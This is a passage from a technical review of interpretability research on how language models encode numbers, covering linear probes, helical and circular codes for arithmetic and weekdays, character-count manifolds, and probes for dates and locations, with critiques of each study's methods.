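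Testing the probe on new numbers exposes this kind of overfitting, and the probes of Zhu and colleagues and Yuchi and colleagues passed such tests. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced another safeguard, which is to train the same probe on labels that only the probe could learn. If the probe does as well on those labels, its accuracy comes from its own flexibility. The random third number in the addition questions was a control of this type.

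Cacioli relied mainly on PCA, which doesn't use the numbers' sizes and so can't fit them. He required the main direction of variation to correlate above 0.80 with log size. He also compared his interventions with ten random directions. The distance results don't have the overfitting problem, because each formula has only two adjustable parameters for 325 distances.

Even good predictions on new data don't show that size is a major part of the representation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network whose inputs depended on two hidden values. With about 100 or more features, a linear probe could read both values almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights. They therefore also ran the regression in reverse and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two values explain:

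$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1-\frac{\text{variation in the activations that the values leave unexplained}}{\text{total variation in the activations}}.$$

This was 0.99 for a network trained to represent the values, with a penalty on large weights, and about 0.2 for the random network.

PCA gives a rough estimate of how much the size of written numbers contributes to the variation in activations. In Llama 2 7B, the direction that AlQuabeh and colleagues found put the numbers in nearly perfect order and accounted for 60% of the variation. The corresponding direction in Pythia accounted for 31%. Size, or something that rises with it such as the number's length, therefore explained much of the variation in this experiment. But the prompts differed in little except the numbers, so size would account for a smaller share in ordinary text.

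### From size to answers

If a model uses the size it stores for a number, that size should affect its answers. Cacioli asked models to compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama 3 was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 89% as the larger quantity went from 1.05 to 3 times the smaller. People show a similar pattern, known as Weber's law. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did.

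On durations and lengths, both models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than chance, although their activations had the same logarithmic layout. Cacioli takes this as evidence that the layout doesn't guarantee the ability to compare sizes. But his durations came in mixed units, such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours", and the activations for equal amounts in different units were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. So the models may have been able to compare sizes but failed to convert units. The units could also explain part of the logarithmic layout, since seconds, minutes, hours and days are in order of size. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but didn't.

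Models can combine a number with its unit to some extent. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a regression on Qwen3-4B's activations recovered how far apart two metric lengths were much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. Comparisons were less accurate when the two quantities were close.

Poor answers can also come from the prompt. In Cacioli's first study, Mistral scored 50% on plain questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, because it always chose the option in the same position. In his follow-up, the same model got at least 99.9% of such questions right.

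To test directly whether the stored size affects answers, Cacioli steered the models along the size direction and measured the change in the probability of each answer. His planned test used plain digits, but the models' accuracy was too high for the intervention to change much, so he repeated the test with the mixed forms. At layer 5 of Llama 3, where the logarithmic layout was weak, the size direction changed the probability 4.1 times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the layout was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. In Mistral, the two ratios were 2.9 and 2.3, so the contrast between early and late layers appears mostly in Llama 3.

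The result for late layers is also open to doubt. In the follow-up, which used a similar intervention and got a similar pattern, Cacioli based the length of the added vector on the length of the probe's weight vector. Activations get longer with depth, so a probe needs smaller weights in late layers, and the vectors he added there were probably much weaker relative to the activations. Comparing them with random vectors of the same length corrects for this only if the effects are large enough to stand out from noise. Late layers might also use a number's size in a way that adding a single vector doesn't disturb.

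Zhu and colleagues had more success in the middle layers of Mistral 7B. They added the size direction at layers 14 to 19 while the model worked out sums, and 73% of its answers became larger. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. The direction therefore affects the output as expected, but they counted any larger answer as a success. They didn't test whether moving the activation by the equivalent of one doubling doubled the answer, as it should if the direction encodes a true scalar value.

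Another of their experiments suggests that addition doesn't use the stored size of the inputs. While Mistral computed 5678 + 1234, they replaced the layer-8 activation at the "8" with the one from the last digit of 9999. A probe decodes that activation as 9999, but the model answered 6913, as if only the last digit had changed, making the number 5679. This fits the evidence that models also store numbers digit by digit.

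Comparison is different, at least in Qwen2.5 7B. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how this model finds the larger of two numbers. The activations for different numbers lie along a curve, but the model uses their position along a single direction. They write the contribution of a number $y$ as $f(y)\,v$, where $v$ is a direction and $f$ rises with $y$ but not in a straight line. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, along a new direction, and the network adds the two:

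$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2).$$

The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly at right angles, so each number has its own coordinate. Neurons in the next layers compare the two coordinates within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results into a single direction that encodes whether the first or second number is larger.

To test this, the researchers copied activations from one question to another. When the model was comparing 3 and 10, activations from a question about 60 and 10 made it answer 3. The copied activations carried the conclusion that the first number was larger, so the model gave the first number in its own question. Copying only the part of the activation along the size directions also changed the answers. Moving an activation around the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ changed the model's probabilities as its position predicted.

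This is the clearest evidence that a projection represents the size of a number in a form that a later computation uses. But the main experiments used only pairs of two-digit numbers with different first digits. The first digit alone decided every comparison, so a direction that tracked the tens and ignored the units could have produced much the same results.

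## Values coded by angle or by position on a curve

A direction that encodes the rough size of a number is enough for most comparisons, but addition also requires the last digit. Language models often encode exact values across several directions, as an angle on a circle or a position along a curve. The projection onto any one of these directions gives only partial information, because very different values can have the same projection.

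### Weekdays on a circle

The simplest case is the circle of weekdays that prompted Olah to revise his definition of linearity. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. In both models, the activations for the starting day lay around a circle.

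Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the seven days are evenly spaced. The projection onto Monday's direction is then 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A Monday vector at 62% of its usual length would also give 0.62. One projection therefore can't distinguish a change of day from a change of strength, but two projections together give both the angle and the length.

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another day's position on it and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the other day's entire activation. They also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, from its center to twice its radius, and recorded the model's top answer at each point. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. Intermediate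 times also fit this pattern, with "very late on Monday" lying slightly towards Tuesday.

In GPT-2, the radius varied along a direction that Engels and colleagues call "intensity", so the whole shape is a cone, as Olah's account of intensity as scaling predicts. But the experiment with different radii recorded only the model's top answer, so it doesn't show whether a longer vector makes the model more confident of the day or has any other effect.

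### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add whole numbers from 0 to 99, each of which is a single token in these models. They describe the activation for a number $a$ as a generalized helix:

$$h_a = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

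$B(a)$ has nine coordinates, one for a straight line and two for each of four circles. The matrix $C$, which they fit by regression, gives each coordinate its own direction in activation space. The period $T$ is how far one has to count to go once around a circle. Before $C$ rescales them, the coordinates of three numbers are:

| | 27 | 28 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 27 | 28 | 37 |
| Circle with period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
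| Circle with period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Circle with period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Circle with period 100 | (−0.13, 0.99) | (−0.19, 0.98) | (−0.68, 0.73) |

The numbers 27 and 37 have the same position on the first three circles because they end in the same digit, so they differ only on the line and the slowest circle. 27 and 28 are almost identical on the slowest circle but far apart on the other three. The fast circles therefore give the last digit, and the line and the slow circle give the approximate size.

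Only the line's coordinate is a scalar value in the sense used so far. For example, the 20 numbers out of 100 that end in 3 or 7 all have a projection of −0.31 onto the first axis of the period-10 circle, though they are spread over the whole range.

Numbers coded as angles on a circle can be added by adding their angles. For 27 + 38, the angles on the period-10 circle are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is 180° after a full turn, the angle for numbers that end in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 97.2° and 136.8°, and their sum of 234° is the angle for 65, with no separate step for carrying.

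Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add in this way, and they traced the steps in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, as in $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, and they couldn't find where this multiplication happens.

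To test the helix, they ran the model on one sum, replaced the activation of the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. They compared this with inserting other approximations of the same activation. For GPT-J, at the best layer for each approximation, the average rises were:

| Inserted in place of the activation | Rise in the answer's score |
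|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in the number | 3.09 |

The circles alone did almost as well as the full helix, so the linear coordinate contributes little to addition, even though a linear probe would find it most easily. This comparison slightly understates the linear coordinate's role because the period-100 circle partly overlaps with it. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, and a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the remaining 20%. Removing the helix's directions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

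The helix is not a complete account of numbers. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, the main directions of variation did better than the helix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix of the sum explained less of the final activation than in the other two models.

GPT-J's mistakes fit a code that stores a number's last digit separately from its size. Of its wrong numeric answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. A model that added positions along a single line would more often miss by 1 or 2.

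Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested addition along a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, added positions along it and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Even with such a high $R^2$, the fit is too imprecise for exact sums. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Adding two numbers with independent errors of that size gives a typical error of about 2.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sum falls within half a unit of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

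### Separate digits and shared waves

Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) describes a related code, in which each digit has its own circle of ten positions. The number 27 would be at position 2 on the tens circle and position 7 on the units circle. The angle on the tens circle would be the same for every number from 20 to 29, whereas the angle on the helix's period-100 circle changes slightly with each number. Digit codes also explain why, in an experiment from the previous section, replacing the activation at the last digit of 5678 changed the number by only 1.

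Base-10 circles also seem to matter for questions that aren't about base 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild: Llama uses Base-10 Addition to Reason About Cyclic Concepts* (2026) trained probes on ordinary addition to find circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. When it changed the positions on these circles while Llama worked on cyclic tasks, the answers changed accordingly. A model may therefore store a starting point on a circle with period 7 or 12 and still do the sum in base 10.

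The same waves appear in the input embeddings of many models. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. They compared linear, logarithmic and sinusoidal probes. The sinusoidal probe gives each candidate number a fixed pattern of sines and cosines, learns a linear map between embeddings and patterns, and picks the number whose pattern matches best. It identified held-out numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers.

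Kadlčík and colleagues say this contradicts the finding by Zhu and colleagues that models encode numbers linearly, but the Kadlčík test counted only exact answers. Over the range 0 to 999, a linear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.999 would still have a typical error of about 9 and round to the right number only about 4% of the time. A linear probe can therefore fail this test even if the embeddings contain a good linear code for approximate size.

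OLMo 2 32B doesn't have the wave pattern in its embeddings, yet it makes errors on only 0.05% of additions, so the pattern isn't necessary for accurate arithmetic. But it seems to help models that have it. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe decoded the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. Adjusting these four embeddings to fit the pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%.

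*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) extended this to activations inside the models. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in all eight models compared. Sinusoidal probes decoded numbers in natural text with over 90% accuracy at most layers, and a probe trained at one middle layer usually worked at the others. But probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to natural text.

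The researchers also steered models that had given a wrong answer towards the pattern for the right one. With the best steering strength at each layer, chosen separately for each model and operation, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. Later layers can therefore use the wave pattern to produce an answer. Shared frequencies are weaker evidence, because *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models can have the same frequencies in their number representations and still differ in whether the numbers are geometrically separable.

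### Where a linear probe fails on a digit

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) compared probes that predicted the first digit of Gemma 2 2B's answers to three-digit additions, using its activations just before it answered. A linear regression did poorly at every layer. A circular probe, which computes an angle from two projections, reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers, as did a logistic probe and a small neural network.

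A linear regression can't fully recover values arranged around a circle because different points on the circle can have the same projection onto a direction. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around the circle, and a linear regression predicts the digit from the two coordinates of each point. The best fit has an $R^2$ of 0.63 but predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 7.1 for both 6 and 8.

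The logistic probe is also linear in the activations, but it uses ten directions, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest score. So the digit can be read linearly, but not well from a single projection assumed to be proportional to it.

The same probes could also predict the correct first digit with more than 90% accuracy on a test set in which half of the model's answers were wrong. Sun and colleagues detected errors with over 90% accuracy by comparing the two predicted digits.

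### Counting characters in a line

The numbers in the previous experiments were written in the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a value that the model has to compute. Old emails and source code often break lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to know how many characters the current line already contains, how wide the lines are, and how long the next word is. Its input consists of tokens of varying length, with no character counts.

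Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tracks the number of characters in the current line, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

A linear regression can have a high $R^2$ even when the code is strongly curved. Suppose the 150 character counts are evenly spaced around half a circle. The projection onto the diameter is then the cosine of the angle, and a linear regression of the count on that projection has an $R^2$ of 0.986. Yet it predicts about 14 for a count of 0, and its predictions for counts of 0 and 10 differ by only 1.3 characters. Around the middle of the range, its predictions for counts 10 characters apart differ by almost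 13.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. If a representation contains the slowest waves of a coordinate, a linear probe can add them up to approximate the coordinate. The error comes from the faster waves the representation leaves out.

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues changed the activation near the end of a 42-character line. Within the six dimensions only, they subtracted the average activation for the real character count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six dimensions increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. They didn't compare these interventions with one along the linear probe's single direction, so their results show that six dimensions are enough but not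 whether fewer would be.

### Why a curve separates neighboring counts better

A model that stores counts along a line has to keep neighboring counts far enough apart to distinguish them despite noise. If the smallest safe gap is 1, a line that starts at zero has to reach a length of 150 to store 150 counts. A circle needs a radius of only about 24 because it curves back towards its start. Two circles with a radius of 2.4 each, one with a period of 150 and the other with a period of 15, together keep every pair of counts at least 1 apart.

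| Code for 150 counts | Dimensions | Longest vector needed |
|---|---|---|
| Line from zero | 1 | 150 |
| One circle | 2 | 23.9 |
| Two circles | 4 | 3.4 |

The fast circle separates neighbors and the slow one separates counts that are 15 apart. With more dimensions, the curve can bend more and so separate counts more finely at the same length. Gurnee and colleagues add that normalization makes long lines even less useful. After rescaling, counts far out on a line have almost the same angle, so 140 and 141 become nearly indistinguishable however far apart they were before.

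This argument concerns good design and doesn't prove that Haiku's code is more precise than a line would be. The single direction's $R^2$ of 0.985 implies a typical error of about 5 characters if the counts are evenly spread. The researchers' 150 logistic probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of 5. So the single direction apparently read the count about as accurately, on average, as the probes that followed the curve.

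Curves have a second advantage when a model compares two values. An attention head compares the current count with the line width by transforming both and taking a dot product. If each value were a single number, the result would be their product, which simply keeps rising with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. If both are angles, the head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount $\varphi$ and compute

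$$\cos(\theta_{\text{count}} + \varphi - \theta_{\text{width}}),$$

which is highest when the count is a certain number of characters below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Before the head's transformation, the vectors for matching counts and widths had a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards it was close to 1, with the peak slightly below the full width. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

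Packing many counts into few dimensions has a side effect that the researchers call ringing. The direction for a count of 50 has a high cosine similarity with the directions for nearby counts, a negative one with those for counts further away, and a positive one again with those for counts further still. A small positive projection onto the direction for 50 could therefore come from a line with a count near 50 or from one with a very different count.

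### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found the counting code using a variant of the sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. Ten of its features responded to position in the line. One was active at counts of about 35 to 55, the next at about 45 to 65, and features for higher counts covered wider ranges. At most counts, two features were active.

Suppose feature A peaks at a count of 45 characters and feature B at 55, and each falls linearly from a strength of 1 to zero over 10 characters on either side. At a count of 48, A has a strength of 0.7 and B has a strength of 0.3. A would also have a strength of 0.7 at 42, but B would be inactive there, so the two strengths together identify the count. Each strength measures how close the count is to that feature's peak and is not proportional to the count itself.

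Each of the ten features has a direction that points to a place on the curve, and mixing two neighboring directions in changing proportions moves the activation along the curve between them. Reconstructing activations from the ten features closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks where the features point. The same activation can therefore be described by ten feature strengths, most of them zero, or by one position on the curve. An autoencoder finds the features without anyone naming the variable first, whereas fitting the curve requires knowing that the variable is a character count. However, the curve replaces ten features and their many interactions with one quantity.

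In a footnote, Gurnee and colleagues interpret the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the activation within the six dimensions as its confidence in that estimate. Engels and colleagues call the equivalent length for weekdays an intensity, and Modell and colleagues treat it as presence. None of the three experiments varied confidence, intensity and presence separately, so the length could represent any of them.

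Similar codes exist in open models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a helix-like curve for character count in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.86 at layer 5 and did worse in later layers. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found features whose strength rises and then falls with position in the line.

### How far one direction reaches

Close to any point, a smooth curve is almost straight, so a single direction can measure the value over a short range. How short depends on how fast the curve turns. On a circular arc, the projection onto the direction of travel at the starting point is the radius times the sine of the angle turned:

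| Turn from the starting point | Projection as a share of distance along the curve | Change in projection per further small step |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 30° | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 60° | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0.64 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.41 | −0.50 |

The projection is nearly proportional to the value up to about 30°. It stops increasing at 90°, and beyond that a larger value gives a smaller projection. On the helix, 30° covers about eight numbers on the period-100 circle but less than one step on the period-10 circle.

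In its last step of predicting a line break, Haiku uses values small enough for straight directions to work well. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word, both between 1 and 15, lie along gently curved paths in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and a flat boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. A single direction can also work over a wide range if only the approximate value matters, as in the comparisons of two-digit numbers that Hindupur and colleagues studied.

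In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested how well a direction represents a value that the text never states. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Changing the mean from 300 to 700 moved the activations along one curve, and changing the spread moved them along another at right angles to the first, so the model represents its estimate separately from its uncertainty. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 within a list, the model's predicted mean followed quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

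A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues take this as evidence of curvature, but a straight code could produce the same result. A probe whose threshold stays near 325 puts both 600 and 650 on the "higher" side and is right half the time, whatever the shape of the code. They found more convincing evidence when they trained one probe direction for each mean. The directions changed gradually from one mean to the next, and it took several dimensions to describe them all.

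Steering gave the clearest evidence that one direction isn't enough over the whole range of means. Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and added a multiple of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. When the output mean reached 500, the spread was much larger than the original 100. Moving the activations along the curve to the same mean kept the spread close to 100. The straight path cuts across the bend in the curve. For an arc that turns by 90°, the midpoint of the straight path is 71% as far from the center as the arc is, in a region where no mean's activations lie. Steering along the straight path moved the projection as intended, but it changed the model's uncertainty along with its estimate.

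## Dates, places and other numerical facts about named things

A model can work out the size of a written number from its digits. The name "Karl Popper" contains no year, so a model that gives 1902 as his birth year has to recall it. Researchers have looked for such recalled values in the activation at the end of a name.

### A map from the last token

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used six datasets, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 names or headlines whose location or date was known. They ran each name or headline through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and trained linear probes (ridge regressions) on the activation at its last token to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books came out between 1950 and 2020, and the *New York Times* headlines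 were published between 2010 and 2020. The probes improved through the first half of the layers and then leveled off, and small neural networks did little better than the linear probes.

Part of the resulting scores requires no language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained regressions on nothing but the spelling of the same names, in the form of counts of short letter sequences. Spelling can reveal a location, since Gurnee and Tegmark had rewritten many ambiguous names to include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County." These are the $R^2$ values on held-out names:

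| Names | Probe on 7B model | Probe on 70B model | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

For places worldwide, spelling leaves 39% of the variation unexplained, and the probe on the largest model explains about three quarters of that. For New York City, the same model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling score. Gurnee and Tegmark had seen the largest model's lead over the smaller models there as a hint that very large models might eventually hold detailed maps of single cities. Garg's comparison with spelling leaves little support for this in the Llama-2 models.

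The world map also appears in other models. Wu and colleagues probed 17 models for latitude and longitude and got an $R^2$ between 0.43 and 0.68 in each, and about zero after shuffling the labels. They used only 45 cities, which may explain their lower scores.

A linear probe on Llama-2 has thousands of weights, so it could memorize many of its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on only the main directions of variation in the activations. With few directions, the probes put names in nearly the right order by location or date, but they needed many more to predict a latitude or year accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the models have their own prominent coordinates, which the probe has to convert into latitudes, longitudes and years.

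They also raised the objection that a probe could output latitudes the model doesn't represent. Suppose a model records only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country, so that France is (1, 0, 0), Japan is (0, 1, 0) and Brazil is (0, 0, 1). A probe with the weights (46, 36, −14) then outputs a reasonable latitude for every place in the three countries, but the latitudes come from the probe's training labels.

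To test this, they trained probes without any examples from one country, state, century or other block, then tested them on that block. They measured error as the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to a name's true position than its own prediction is. This error is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random guessing. In the 70B model, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out a century barely changed it (0.115 to 0.119). Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing.

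The probes tended to place a country they hadn't been trained on in the right direction from the center of the map, but at the wrong distance. Unrelated features for each country couldn't produce this pattern. Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak evidence for a learned map, because the model could instead have features for larger regions that span several countries. They guess that the model uses a mesh, representing each place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales.

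### Moving a city

A probe can't show that a model uses the coordinates found in its activations. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for use on a small scale with one neuron in the 7B model, whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They fixed the neuron's activation at different values while the model completed sentences ending in "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

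In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then changed the city's activation in small steps, moving the probe's reading either towards the true location or away from it. After each edit, the model had to complete "*city* is located in the country of".

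Eighty steps towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while eighty steps away from it lowered accuracy by 49.6 points, to almost zero. The philosophical paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes this asymmetry and uses the experiment as an example of how to test whether a model exploits a spatial structure.

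Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already close to its best accuracy. But if a loss of 49.6 points took accuracy to almost zero, the model started at about 50% and had many wrong answers left to correct. If the model had used the coordinates that the probe reads to name countries, moving cities to their true locations should have corrected more of those answers.

The editing method may also exaggerate the damage. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the probe's error by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 5, then 80 steps towards the truth shrink an error of 10° to 0.2°, while 80 steps away enlarge it to about 500°, which is outside the range of valid coordinates. An edit that large could ruin the answer even if the model doesn't use coordinates. They report no comparison with random edits of the same size in this experiment.

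Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then edited Tokyo's activation so that a probe for coordinates output those of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. The coordinates apparently influence the predicted country without determining it.

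### Partial least squares and monotonic representation

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, set a stricter test. If a direction encodes birth years, larger pushes along it should change the model's answer more, and a push backwards should make the year earlier.

They chose six properties (birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude) and 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They asked a model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and stored the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. Their regression target was the model's own answer, so a good fit means the activation predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes.

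To find directions, they used partial least squares (PLS). Let each row of $X$ be one name's activation and let $y$ list the answers, both with their averages subtracted. The first PLS component is the unit vector

$$w_1 = \frac{X^{\top}y}{\lVert X^{\top}y\rVert},$$

which is the direction along which projections vary most closely with the answers. The method then removes from $X$ everything that these projections account for and repeats the calculation to get the next component. An ordinary regression on the first few projections gives the prediction. Principal component analysis ignores $y$, so it would choose a direction that varies a lot with, say, nationality over one that varies only slightly but in step with the year.

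In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, seven components predicted birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The best $R^2$ was 0.43 for elevation and at least 0.79 for the other properties. Across four models, two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the best $R^2$, although an activation has thousands of dimensions.

A number line has only one dimension. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the first component for birth years reached between 50% and 60% of the best $R^2$, which is an $R^2$ of about 0.5. Projecting onto this direction therefore leaves about half of the variation in birth years unexplained.

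Heinzerling and Inui call a property linearly represented if the difference between two entities' activations is always a positive multiple of one vector $u$. (The condition makes sense only if one subtracts the entity with the smaller value from the one with the larger.) The representation is monotonic if larger values also go with larger multiples. For entities $h$, $i$ and $j$ with values $q_h > q_i > q_j$, this means

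$$x_h - x_j = \alpha_{hj}\,u, \qquad x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij}\,u, \qquad \alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij}.$$

The definition guarantees that the projections follow the order of the years, but not their spacing. The conductor Hans von Bülow was born in 1830, Karl Popper in 1902 and Gabriel García Márquez in 1927. If the projection increased by one unit per year, Popper and García Márquez would lie 72 and 97 units from von Bülow. Distances of 1 and 1.01 units would also satisfy the definition.

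Real activations can't satisfy the definition literally, because Popper and García Márquez differ in much more than their birth years. Heinzerling and Inui therefore tested it by adding multiples of a PLS component to the activations at and around the name, in five neighboring layers, and recording the model's new answer. They scaled the multiples so that −1 and 1 correspond to the ends of the range of projections in their training data.

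### Popper's birth year as a staircase

For Karl Popper, edits along the first component produced these answers from the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Edit | Birth year given |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 1941 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1932 |
| 0.3 | 1929 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1902 |
| −0.1 | 1887 |
| −0.2 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 |
| −0.4 to −0.7 | 1619 |
| −0.8 | 1888 |
| −0.9 and −1.0 | 1815 |

Forward edits never make the year earlier, but the steps are very uneven. An edit of 0.3 adds 27 years. If the projection were proportional to the year, an edit of 1.0 would add 90 years and give 1992, but it gives 1941. Backward edits produce years that drop from 1883 to 1619 and then return to 1888, so the year for Popper isn't fully monotonic along the first component.

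The fifth component worked better for editing, although it matters less for predicting the answers. As the edit went from −1.0 to 1.0, the year rose through 1880, 1882, 1902, 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012. The best direction for reading a value can therefore differ from the best one for changing it.

The model's answers for the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, changed in larger jumps. The unedited model answered 40,000. An edit of 0.1 along the first population component gave 10 million, and an edit of 0.2 gave 1.3 billion. The answer then stayed the same until an edit of 0.5 raised it to 7.5 billion. In the other direction, the largest edit gave 12,000.

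These steps aren't equal on a logarithmic scale either, though models seem to use one for written durations and lengths. Successive edits multiply the answer by 250, 130, 1, 1 and about 6, while all the backward edits together divide it by only 3.3. The rank correlation between edit and answer is still 0.98, because it measures only whether the answers are in order. Popper's first component also scores 0.91 despite the year 1619.

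Heinzerling and Inui point out that 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion are population figures for China and the Earth, which the model has probably seen many times. They suggest that common numerals and the way a model splits numbers into tokens both contribute to the jumps. Llama 2 writes a year one digit at a time, so a small shift that makes "6" slightly more likely than "8" as the second digit changes the answer by two centuries.

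The model's answers could change in steps even if its internal scale is smooth, because the answer can stay the same until another year becomes more likely. The experiment recorded only the answers. The probabilities of all the possible years would show whether the average predicted year moves smoothly between jumps. The steps do show that shifting the projection by a fixed amount doesn't add a fixed number of years to the answer.

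Averaged over 100 held-out names per property, the rank correlation between edit and answer was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth years, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to predict from the activations, so edits can change answers in an orderly way even when the probe predicts the property poorly.

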